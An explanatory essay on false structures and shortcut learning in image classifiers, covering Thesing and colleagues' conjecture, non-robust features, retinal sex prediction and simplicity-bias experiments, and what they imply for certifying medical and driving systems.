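# False structures in image classifiers and what they mean for safety-critical uses

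## What a false structure is

A false structure is a rule that correctly labels every image in a classifier's training set but differs, on other images, from the rule the classifier's makers wanted it to learn. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) defined the term in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* and conjectured that deep neural networks classify images so well because they learn false structures. If they are right, a network that labels cats correctly has probably not learned to recognise them by the whiskers, paws and pointy ears that people use.

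If that is right, it is a problem for the many people who already rely on image classifiers where a mistake can injure someone. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. Radiology, the reading of medical scans, accounted for 77.5% of those authorised from 2023 to 2025. Self-driving cars also use image recognition to pick out pedestrians and traffic signs.

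### Basic terms

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Nearly all classifiers are now deep neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. To train one, people label a large collection of images, called the training set, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network's labels match the human ones as closely as possible. Many developers now start from a vision encoder, a large pretrained network that turns images into numerical features, and train only a small classifier on those features.

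A network can memorise its training examples, so a good score on them proves little. Developers therefore keep back a separate set of labelled images, the test set, and use it to measure the finished classifier's performance. The FDA's glossary of AI terms defines test data as data not given to the algorithm during training, and adds that for medical products they should be independent of the training data. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, the purpose of the test set is to "confirm the expected performance" of a system before it goes on the market.

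A test set can be independent in this sense and still resemble the training set in every accidental respect, for instance because both came from the same hospital and scanner. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that the data in training, testing and real use all come from one distribution. Distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails and the images a system meets in use differ from those its developers trained and tested it on. Their example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes, but *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same, so a pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian. Fog, a blurred camera or a loose sensor mounting can have the same effect.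 In hospitals, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, models often fail at new sites because the scanners, imaging protocols or patients differ. In label shift, another kind of shift defined in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), the inputs look the same as before but the labels change, as can happen when medical knowledge advances.

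Sensitivity and specificity describe a yes-or-no classifier better than plain accuracy does. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. A classifier can score high on one and much lower on the other. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* compared an AI system with two radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. The system had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 63.9%, while one of the radiologists had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 93.2%. The system therefore missed far fewer abnormalities than that radiologist but raised far more false alarms.

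Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an appointed body, that a system meets the safety requirements for its use. For aircraft, the EU's 2018 aviation regulation, as published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), requires "an appropriate assessment" that a product complies with the rules, and a certificate to attest it. Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States are instead cleared by the FDA once it finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Such decisions often rest on an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough. The argument holds only for declared operating conditions, meaning the places, equipment, weather and populations for which the makers say the system is fit. Hodge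 and colleagues warn that nobody can assume the guarantees still apply outside those conditions.

### The fire truck and the blue line

Thesing and colleagues introduce their idea with a thought experiment. A woman sits in a room in a foreign country whose language she does not know, and a teacher shows her many pictures. Whenever a picture contains a fire truck, she hears the local word for "fire truck". By accident, every picture of a fire truck also has a small but clearly visible horizontal blue line in one corner, and no other picture has a line.

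She could take the word to mean "fire truck", "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or just "line", since all four fit everything she has seen. More pictures of the same kind will not help her, because all four meanings fit those too. An exam will not help either if its fire trucks also carry the line, because she will get full marks whichever meaning she has settled on.

The four readings give different results only when someone changes the pictures. In the table, *f* stands for the intended meaning and *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ for the others.

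| Change to the picture | *f*: fire truck | *g*₁: horizontal blue line | *g*₂: blue line | *g*₃: any line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the line beside a truck | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Tilt the line beside a truck | right | wrong | right | right |
| Turn the line beside a truck green | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Draw a horizontal blue line where there is no truck | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
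| Draw a tilted green line where there is no truck | right | right | right | wrong |

The last row shows the weakness of the loosest rule, *g*₃: it accepts any line, including a stray one, and ordinary street photographs contain many lines. Thesing and colleagues discuss only the first three rows, where *g*₃ looks the most robust because only erasing the line makes it fail.

They also write that such changes can reduce the success rate on the test set from 100% to 0%. This is true for the pictures with trucks, but erasing lines does not change the pictures without lines. For someone who has learned *g*₁, sensitivity therefore drops to zero while specificity stays at 100%. An attacker would also have to draw lines on the other pictures to reduce both.

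A neural network is trained to match the labels, and all four rules match them perfectly, so nothing in the labels favours the truck over the line. Thesing and colleagues ask why anyone should then expect the trained network to have learned the right rule, which they observe is much more complex and probably harder to learn.

Later papers call the blue line a proxy, a cue in the image that a false structure follows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a closely related term, shortcut, for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. A false structure has to agree with the intended rule on the training set, whereas a shortcut has to do well on ordinary test data. The rule "horizontal blue line" is both, as long as the trucks in the test data also have the line.

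### The definition

The formal definition uses a set *M* of all the images in question and a smaller set *T* inside it, the training set. It also uses a list of statements, one for each label, such that exactly one statement is true of each image. In the example, the statements are "*x* shows a fire truck" and "*x* does not show a fire truck". The function *f* assigns to each image the number of its true statement, which is 1 if the image shows a fire truck and 0 if it does not. Thesing and colleagues call *f*, together with the list of statements, the original structure.

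A false structure is a second function *g* with its own list of statements, every one of which differs from its counterpart in the first list. It has to meet two conditions:

- *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x* in *T*;
- the set *C* of images outside *T* for which *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) is not empty.

The two rules agree on every image in the training set but disagree on some images outside it. If only some of the statements differ, *g* is a partial false structure. For example, if the labels are "fire truck", "ambulance" and "bus", a rule that is always right about buses but relies on a blue line to tell fire trucks from ambulances is a partial false structure. At least two statements must differ, because an image that *g* labels differently is removed from one category and added to another.

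Under this definition, whether a false structure exists depends on the task and the training set, so one can exist even if no neural network ever learns it. The definition also doesn't specify how often *g* must differ from *f*, so a rule that is wrong on one image in a billion qualifies, as does one that is wrong on half of all images.

Thesing and colleagues suggest a remedy for that second gap but do not develop it. A probability measure *P* on the images would give the chance of meeting each kind of image. Then *P*(*C*), the probability of meeting an image on which *f* and *g* disagree, would indicate how bad it would be to learn *g* instead of *f*.

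*P*(*C*) depends heavily on the choice of *P*. If *P* describes a test set in which every truck carries the line and nothing else does, *P*(*C*) for the blue-line rule is zero. If *P* describes a city where no truck carries the line, every truck belongs to *C*. The rule is the same in both cases, but a distribution shift has moved probability onto the images where the rule fails.

For a yes-or-no task, *P*(*C*) is also a weighted sum of the two error rates. With *p* as the share of true cases,

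*P*(*C*) = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose one street image in a thousand shows a fire truck and no image contains a blue line. The blue-line rule then misses every truck, so its sensitivity is zero, even though *P*(*C*) is only 0.001 and its accuracy is 99.9%. A small *P*(*C*) is therefore not very reassuring when the rare cases are the ones that matter.

### The conjecture

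Thesing and colleagues conjecture that current training "forces the neural network to learn a different (false) structure". They meant the conjecture to explain both why deep learning succeeds so well at classification and why the resulting networks are so unstable. Instability here means that a change to the image too small to matter to a person changes the label the network gives it. Researchers call it an adversarial attack when someone picks such a change on purpose. The conjecture has three parts.

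- **Success.** The false structure correlates well with the original one, so the network scores highly.
- **Instability.** The false structure is itself unstable, which leaves the network open to adversarial attacks.
- **Simplicity.** The false structure is simpler than the original one. The network needs fewer examples to learn it, and the training algorithm settles on it more easily.

Simplicity is meant to explain why training arrives at the false structure, and success is meant to explain why nobody notices it. The definition does not require a false structure to be simple or unstable, so these are additional claims. For example, if every fire truck in a training set happened to be red, "red truck with a ladder" could be a false structure. It would be false because some fire trucks are yellow, but it would not be unstable, because an invisible change to a picture would not make a red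 truck look yellow. It is disputed how well the word "false" describes the rules that real networks learn.

Thesing and colleagues do not expect anyone to prove the conjecture, because computers train networks with inexact arithmetic and rarely, if ever, reach the exact optimum that a theorem would describe. They therefore treat it as a postulate that mathematics and experiments can support but not prove, and compare it to the postulate in physics that the speed of light is constant.

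They support the conjecture partly with a theorem, a revised form of which Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) later published in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. For specially constructed classification problems, any network of a fixed size that gets the training and test data right will change its answer under arbitrarily small changes to some of those data points, even though a stable and accurate network of another size exists. Bastounis and colleagues attribute this instability to a feature that tracks the right answer closely but is itself unstable, which is a small-scale example of the conjecture. The theorem does not show that networks trained on photographs behave this way.

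For photographs, Thesing and colleagues point to earlier experiments by other researchers. Networks confidently gave everyday labels to images that no person could recognise. Changing a single pixel was enough to change a label, and one nearly invisible pattern, added to every image in a test set, changed more than 90% of the labels. Thesing and colleagues also ran two small experiments on artificial data. They call the earlier evidence overwhelming. It is strong evidence of instability, and makes it hard to believe that those networks used the features people use. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the conjecture, because none of the three findings shows what rule a network learned instead, or that this rule was simpler. Thesing and colleagues say that fully establishing the conjecture would take a vast research programme to characterise the false structures.

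### The consequences they drew

They conclude that nobody can remove instability from these networks without a guarantee that training has produced no false structure, and that providing one might require a complete overhaul of modern AI. They add that such networks do not capture human intelligence. A network's predictions also become harder to trust because nobody knows which rule it has learned.

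Thesing and colleagues also see benefits in false structures. The rules that networks find need very little data and computing power yet generalise rather well, so for some classification problems the human brain may be "a complete overkill". A false structure might also carry information that people miss, and might even allow accurate predictions that the original structure could not. Thesing and colleagues connect this to a question about the limits of artificial and human intelligence, from the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of problems for the twenty-first century. If correct, their conjecture implies that networks cannot match people's stability and that people cannot detect some of the patterns networks use.

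## In what sense the learned rules are false

Under the formal definition, almost any classifier that ever makes a mistake has learned a false structure, even if it uses exactly the features people use. The word "false" suggests the much stronger claim that the network has learned the wrong thing, like a student who thinks the foreign word for "fire truck" means "blue line".

### One mistake is enough

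Suppose a two-class classifier *h* agrees with the original structure *f* on every image in the training set *T* and makes a single mistake elsewhere, labelling a photograph of a fire truck, *x*₀, "no fire truck". Its two statements are "*h* labels *x* a fire truck" and "*h* labels *x* no fire truck", and exactly one of them is true of each image. Both statements differ from their counterparts for *f*, because they have the opposite truth values at *x*₀, so this one error is enough to make *h* a false structure.

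With more than two labels, a single error produces only a partial false structure. A full one requires every label to be involved in at least one mistake. For a thousand labels, 500 mistakes could be enough.

The argument does not depend on what *h* looks at. A rule could check for wheels, a ladder and a siren and still meet the definition by missing one truck behind a tree. A trainee radiologist who reads every film in her course correctly and misreads one the following year also meets it. A rule that follows a pattern no person could see is not a false structure if it is right about every image in *M*. The informal claim that networks do not use whiskers and paws can therefore be true where the formal one is false, and vice versa. The definition is also oddly strict, because it excludes a network that has learned the blue line but gets one training image wrong, unless someone removes that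 image from *T*.

A recent definition of shortcuts, from Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, has the same problem. They call a feature "core" if it takes the same value on two images exactly when the two have the same true label. Another feature is a shortcut relative to the core feature if the network's mistaken reliance on it is greater, as measured on pairs of images where the two features conflict. They prove that if a core feature exists and the network's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 100%, a shortcut also exists, and they conclude that existing models almost inevitably risk shortcut learning. But their definition allows the network's own output to count as a feature. That output ordinarily gets the highest possible shortcut score, because the network is wrong on every pair where its output conflicts with the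 true labels. The theorem therefore applies equally to a network that follows a blue line and to one that fails only on badly blurred photographs.

An engineer who is told only that a network has learned a false structure therefore knows little more than that the network is imperfect. The success part of the conjecture adds only that the network scores well on tests, which nobody doubted. The substantive claims are that the learned rule is unstable and that it is simpler than the intended one, and both could turn out to be wrong.

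### Three questions about a cue

Li and colleagues also point out that researchers use "shortcut" in three senses: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that a tiny change can disrupt. Much of the disagreement over false structures comes from confusing properties like these, so it helps to check a cue for each one separately.

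- Do people use it to decide on the label?
- Does a change to the image too small to matter to a person destroy it?
- Does it still go with the label where the classifier is in use?

The answers vary independently, as five cases show.

| Cue | Do people use it? | Does a tiny change destroy it? | Does it still go with the label in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler beside a skin lesion | No, though they can see it | No | Only where doctors measure mainly the lesions that worry them |
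| Grass behind a cow | A little | No | In a pasture, yes; on a beach, no |
| Trace of a camera's processing | No | Often | Only while each camera photographs the same kind of case |
| Fine pixel pattern | No | Yes | Yes, on new images from the same source |
| Real sign of disease that people cannot see | No | Unknown until someone tests it | Yes, unless something masks it |

Suppose dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them. Rulers then correlate with cancer in their archive, and they are a large, robust cue. The cue stops predicting cancer when patients photograph their own moles at home.

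Grass is a less clear-cut case because cows do stand on it. It is decent evidence for a drone that counts cattle in a pasture, and people also rely on such context a little. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object in its expected setting, but their judgements suffer much less than a network's when the setting is missing. They also cite a network that described a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep".

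The camera trace matters when, for example, a cancer clinic and a screening centre use different scanners, so that the marks left by each scanner's software correlate with the diagnosis. Some current vision encoders register such traces. Resaving the file in another format may be enough to remove them.

Under the full conjecture, a learned structure is false if people do not use it and tiny changes to the image can alter it. The pixel pattern meets both conditions, and the camera trace often does. Rulers and grass, which are among the most familiar examples of networks going wrong, do not, because an invisible change cannot remove them from an image. A network might still detect rulers in an unstable way, but that would be a fault in the detector. The hidden sign of disease is an awkward case. People do not use it, so a network that relied on it would have learned the wrong structure in the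 informal sense, but a hospital would want a network that could detect it.

### Shortcuts and non-robust features

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a rule that works on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data of a different kind. A network that has only memorised its training images has learned a false structure but not a shortcut, because it fails on new images of the same kind.

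Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. It learned position, and did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", and that usually nobody can write down the intended rule for a complex problem. The original structure *f* has the same problem. Whether a classifier errs on a toy fire truck, or on a fire truck that is nine-tenths hidden, depends on which images its makers count as showing a fire truck, and they have probably never decided that for such cases.

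The second question, about tiny changes, is the subject of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them a feature is any function *φ* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y* · *φ*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0.

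It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change *δ* from a permitted set of small changes:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *φ*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test for every *γ*. It is good evidence of the correct label on unaltered images, but an attacker can change an image so that the feature misleads the classifier.

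To show that such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network in the normal way. They then chose a new class for each training image, altered the image imperceptibly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. For example, a picture that anyone would call a dog was now labelled a cat. They trained a fresh network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels. They did this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and for a selection from the larger ImageNet collection.

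| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed swap of classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result. The fixed swap labels every dog as, say, a cat, so a network that had learned what dogs visibly look like would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored far higher because the invisible patterns often outweighed the visible ones.

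This result supports part of the conjecture but counts against calling the learned structures "false". Networks of that time picked up patterns that people could not see and that tiny changes destroyed. But the patterns carried over to new photographs, so they were real regularities in the data. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is a "human" phenomenon, because a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, and people decide which changes should not matter.

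Other researchers have disputed how much the experiment proves. Eric Wallace objected that the new labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the second network may only have picked up what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried that information, which seems right, apart from a small leak of robust features that they acknowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a harder test. If these features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and the paper concludes that it cannot.

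*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) complicates the question of which features people use. It hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do look at, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Thesing and colleagues include whiskers in the list of human features that opens their paper. A network could rely on whiskers and still be unstable, because they cover so few pixels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes another group of attacks, called adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and use no feature of the data. So a network that changes its label after a tiny alteration has not necessarily learned an unstable cue, and the instability part of the conjecture needs more evidence than a list of successful attacks.

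### Artefacts and stand-ins for concepts

Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, adds a third possibility to real patterns and noise. This is the artefact, a systematic, repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener will conclude that the horn has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do.

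Buckner's closest parallel to a neural network is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots at the jump, however many waves they add. The overshoot correctly marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. Buckner suggests that it could help someone reading a heart trace pick out the phases of a beat, but could cause a serious mistake if they used the height to calibrate a pacemaker. He proposes sorting features by asking first whether they predict anything, then whether people can make sense of them, and, if people cannot, whether they are artefacts or patterns in the data that only a machine can detect. Patterns that people cannot detect can still be real, as are the contrasts, invisible to most people, that birds with four types of colour receptor see in each other's plumage.

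To tell the two apart, Buckner recommends training many different kinds of network on the same data and trusting a feature more if it turns up in all of them. This should identify quirks of a particular network design, but it will not help with the blue line or the ruler, which are in the photographs, where any design can detect them.

Buckner also connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green before some future date or blue after it. The evidence fits both words, just as the fire-truck pictures fit four rules. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that has mostly served them well, though mature sciences gradually discard it. A network did not evolve this sense, which is a reason to be wary of the rules it learns but also to expect it to find things people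 have missed.

The term "functional concept proxy", from Boge's *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), is probably a better description than "false". It refers to something inside a network that functions as a concept in every task of some set but fails to do so in at least one task outside the set. This kind of proxy is part of the network, unlike the ruler, which is a proxy in the image. One of Boge's examples is an image-generating network in which researchers found internal units associated with trees. As they switched off more of these units, the trees disappeared from the pictures, so the units were functioning as a concept. In the same kind of network, other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that anything with a concept of a bedroom would not connect it with smudges, and that the network had learned correlations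 between pixels.

On this view, the practical question is how far the set of tasks extends. Boge likens a network whose cue stops working outside the training and test data to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer for hints. In the opposite case, which Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans problem, the network's cue works widely but humans lack the concepts to understand it. A hidden sign of disease would be an example.

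### Must a safe classifier use the features people use?

Many people's worry about false structures rests on an argument that rarely appears in full. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who declares a classifier safe needs grounds to expect correct labels on images that nobody has tested.
2. A test score provides such grounds only for images like those in the test.
3. For other images, the grounds must come from knowing which cues the classifier follows, and that these will go on matching the label.
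4. People can know this only about cues that they use themselves.
5. Therefore nobody should declare a classifier safe unless it uses the features people use.

The fire-truck exam shows that a good test score does not guarantee good performance on other kinds of images, and two networks with the same score can fail on different images. The requirement to know which cue a network uses is more debatable. A manufacturer could specify narrow operating conditions and test the network thoroughly within them, without examining its inner workings. This can work, but someone has to decide which conditions to list, and without knowing the cue, that person cannot tell what might disrupt it.

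The argument fails at the step from knowing a cue to using it. People can see a ruler without using it to diagnose cancer, and forecasters understand Doppler shifts that no one can see in a cloud. It would be enough that somebody can identify and measure the cue. Restricting a classifier to human features would not guarantee safety either, since it might well inherit human blind spots. Geirhos and colleagues remark that in medicine and other safety-critical work the aim may be to improve on people.

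In another well-documented case, networks learned an accurate cue that experts cannot see. Poplin and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. From a photograph alone, a network could tell a patient's sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. Given one man and one woman, it would rank them in the right order 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93 with a tool that requires no programming. For one of their validation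 images, the network's prediction differed from the patient's recorded sex but matched the patient's genetic sex.

Another objection is that experts often cannot state their own cues either. A radiologist may be sure that something is wrong with a scan before she can say what. Boge discusses what philosophers call tacit representations, which guide behaviour without reaching words or awareness. If patients accept this in a doctor, it seems unfair to demand a full list of cues from a machine. But the comparison is not quite even, because a second radiologist has the same kind of eyes and similar training, and can guess that fog on the film or an odd angle will mislead her colleague. Nobody can anticipate a network's mistakes in this way. Buckner cites an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels networks had given to adversarial images, but Boge replies that the experiment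 used a selection of images on which human and machine vision still roughly agreed.

The retinal work also shows the problem with a cue that nobody can name. Korot and colleagues trained their network on photographs of mostly healthy volunteers, where it was 86.5% accurate, then tested it on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where accuracy fell to 78.6%. The different camera and hospital seem to have had little effect, because accuracy was still 85.4% in eyes with a healthy fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision. In eyes with disease there, it was only 69.4%. A cautious manufacturer would have listed the camera model among the operating conditions, and perhaps the patients' age, but could more easily have left out a healthy fovea. As Korot and colleagues point out, there had been a hint in heat maps of Poplin and colleagues' network, where ophthalmologists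 had repeatedly seen the macula, the region around the fovea, highlighted for predictions of sex. But the maps did not show what the network was detecting there, so a manufacturer could not have used them to work out how much disease would disturb that cue.

The cue may also be weaker in sick eyes generally. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.80 from photographs of this type in a mixed population of patients. The cue is surprisingly robust to poor image quality, though. Korot and colleagues' network was still 77.0% accurate on photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to read.

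Researchers have since identified part of the cue. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* recounts earlier work that measured features people can name, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. Women had a more oval disc on average, and together the features gave an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. That is well below 0.97, but the earlier work used 111 photographs and Poplin and colleagues used more than 1.7 million, so the gap does not show how much of the cue cannot be described. Much of it remains unexplained. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a 2026 study, heat maps of the network's attention have not revealed which features are responsible.

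Identifying a cue can be hard even for the people who planted it. In one experiment on artificial data, Thesing and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical stripes, and made the vertical ones imperceptibly brighter. The network classified every new image of this kind correctly, but misclassified every image in which they had reversed the brightness difference. It seemed to have learned to add up the brightness. But when they made the difference smaller, its accuracy was 98.5% on the new images and 0.6% on the reversed ones, which a pure brightness rule would not produce. They concluded that the real rule was probably close to that one, but could not say exactly what it was.

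A classifier can be safe without using human features, but its makers will find its safety harder to show and will need more direct evidence from the places where people will use it. If the classifier predicts a patient's sex, they can get that evidence easily, because the right answer is in the patient's record. If they claimed that a network could detect a disease years before any other test, they would have nothing to compare its results with at the time. If a second illness masked the cue the network used, they might find out only when patients it had cleared fell ill.

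## Why training favours the simpler rule

Thesing and colleagues added cues to two artificial datasets to test one part of their conjecture, that training settles on a false structure because it is easier to learn.

### Seven examples against ten thousand

The first experiment uses pairs of numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, instead of images. The label depends only on *x*₁:

*f*(*x*) = ⌈20/*x*₁⌉ mod 2.

A pair is labelled 1 if 20 divided by *x*₁, rounded up, is odd, and 0 if it is even. As *x*₁ rises from 20/27 (about 0.74) to 1, the rounded result falls from 27 to 21, so the label switches six times and the range divides into seven stretches. The narrowest is less than 0.03 wide. Thesing and colleagues kept every training example at least 0.01 away from a switch, so that changing *x*₁ by less than 0.01 would never change the correct label.

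The second number, *x*₂, is the proxy. In some training sets it was 0.0001 when the label was 1 and 0 when the label was 0. In the others it was always 0. Each network was then tested with the proxy present and with it absent. A network that had learned the proxy would be right every time in the first test and output 0 for every input in the second, while one that had learned the intended rule would be right in both.

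| Training examples | Proxy present? | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7, one from each stretch | Yes | The proxy |
| 5,000 | Yes | The proxy |
| 5,000 | No | Neither rule |
| 10,000 | No | The intended rule |

(A few lines of the paper describe the last training set as containing the proxy, which is a misprint.)

The networks were large enough for the task. Each had one hidden layer of 104 units, and Thesing and colleagues proved that a network of this size can follow the intended rule everywhere except very close to the switches, with arbitrarily low training error. Even 28 units would be enough. The network trained on 5,000 examples with the proxy could therefore have represented the intended rule, but training led it to the other one.

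They conclude that the intended rule is impossible to learn from data containing the proxy, however many examples there are. Their evidence is too limited to show this, because they report only one network for each of two training-set sizes. They also leave open how often training produces a false structure. The contrast between 5,000 and 10,000 examples is uncertain too. Both networks went through their data 30,000 times in batches of 50, so the one with more data had its weights adjusted six million times and the other three million. The longer training may have mattered as much as the extra examples. This does not affect the main comparison, because the seven-example network needed only 30,000 adjustments to learn the proxy.

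It is a little surprising that a network can learn so faint a cue, because plain gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. A weight on an input of 0.0001 would therefore change very slowly. Thesing and colleagues used Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the adjustment for each weight separately, which probably helped.

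### Sixty striped images

In the second experiment, each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows a light horizontal or vertical stripe, three pixels wide, on a dark background. The images with vertical stripes are imperceptibly brighter. The stripe can sit in 30 positions in each direction, which gives 60 training images.

On a scale where dark is 0 and light is 1, Thesing and colleagues lowered every pixel by *a* = 0.01 in the horizontal images and raised it by the same amount in the vertical ones. Over a whole image this shift adds up. The stripe covers 3 × 32 = 96 pixels, so the pixel values of an unshifted image sum to 96, and a shift of *a* in all 1,024 pixels changes the sum by 1,024*a*. For the training images this gives:

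- horizontal stripe: 96 − 10.24 = 85.76;
- vertical stripe: 96 + 10.24 = 106.24.

The rule "vertical if the sum is above 96" therefore labels all 60 images correctly without using the direction of the stripe. If someone reverses the colour code, the sums swap and the rule mislabels every image, although each pixel has changed by only 0.02.

Thesing and colleagues tested the trained network on 1,000 images with each code, and then repeated the test with smaller shifts.

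| Size of the shift *a* | Accuracy, original code | Accuracy, reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 to 0.010 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.008 to 0.009 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.007 to 0.008 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.006 to 0.007 | 98.5% | 0.6% |

The brightness rule would score 100% with the original code and 0% with the reversed code in every row. A threshold slightly above or below 96 would not explain the figures either. It would make the network wrong on some images with the original code and right on about as many with the reversed code, but in the third row accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the original code and did not rise with the reversed code. An error rate of 1.3% to 1.5% is close to one in sixty, so perhaps the network made its errors at a single position of the stripe. That would mean its rule depended on where the light pixels were as well as on their sum.

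The rule also varied between training runs. Thesing and colleagues ran their code a few times to obtain a network that scored exactly 0% on the reversed images, because some runs produced a slightly different false structure. The data and network design were the same, and only the random starting weights differed. A description of the rule in one network may therefore not fit another.

This experiment lacks the comparison that makes the first one informative. No network was trained on stripes without the brightness difference, so the result does not show that stripe direction is harder to learn than brightness.

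### When the data count against the simple rule

In both experiments the proxy predicts the label perfectly, as the definition of a false structure requires, so the data contain no evidence for the intended rule over the proxy. Anyone given the seven pairs of numbers would probably choose the second number too, and a person would do better on the stripes only because people can't see the difference in brightness. An experiment can show that networks are biased towards simple rules only if it includes examples on which the simple rule fails.

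Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as accurately as that feature allows. By this measure, the proxy in Thesing and colleagues' first experiment needs one piece and the intended rule needs six.

Shah and colleagues' main data set had 50 coordinates. A single cut on one coordinate could separate the classes, while each of the other 49 had five alternating bands and needed four cuts. At first, every coordinate predicted the label perfectly. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates among the examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. They then made the simple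 coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that a network relying on it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. Any of the other coordinates would have allowed 100%, but the networks still relied only on the simple one.

They found the same preference in images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, and the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this test and reaches a less extreme conclusion. It treats the strongest components of a trained network as its most important features and reports that, by this measure, networks are generally sensitive to the photograph too. A network may therefore learn the complex feature even when its predictions don't depend on it.

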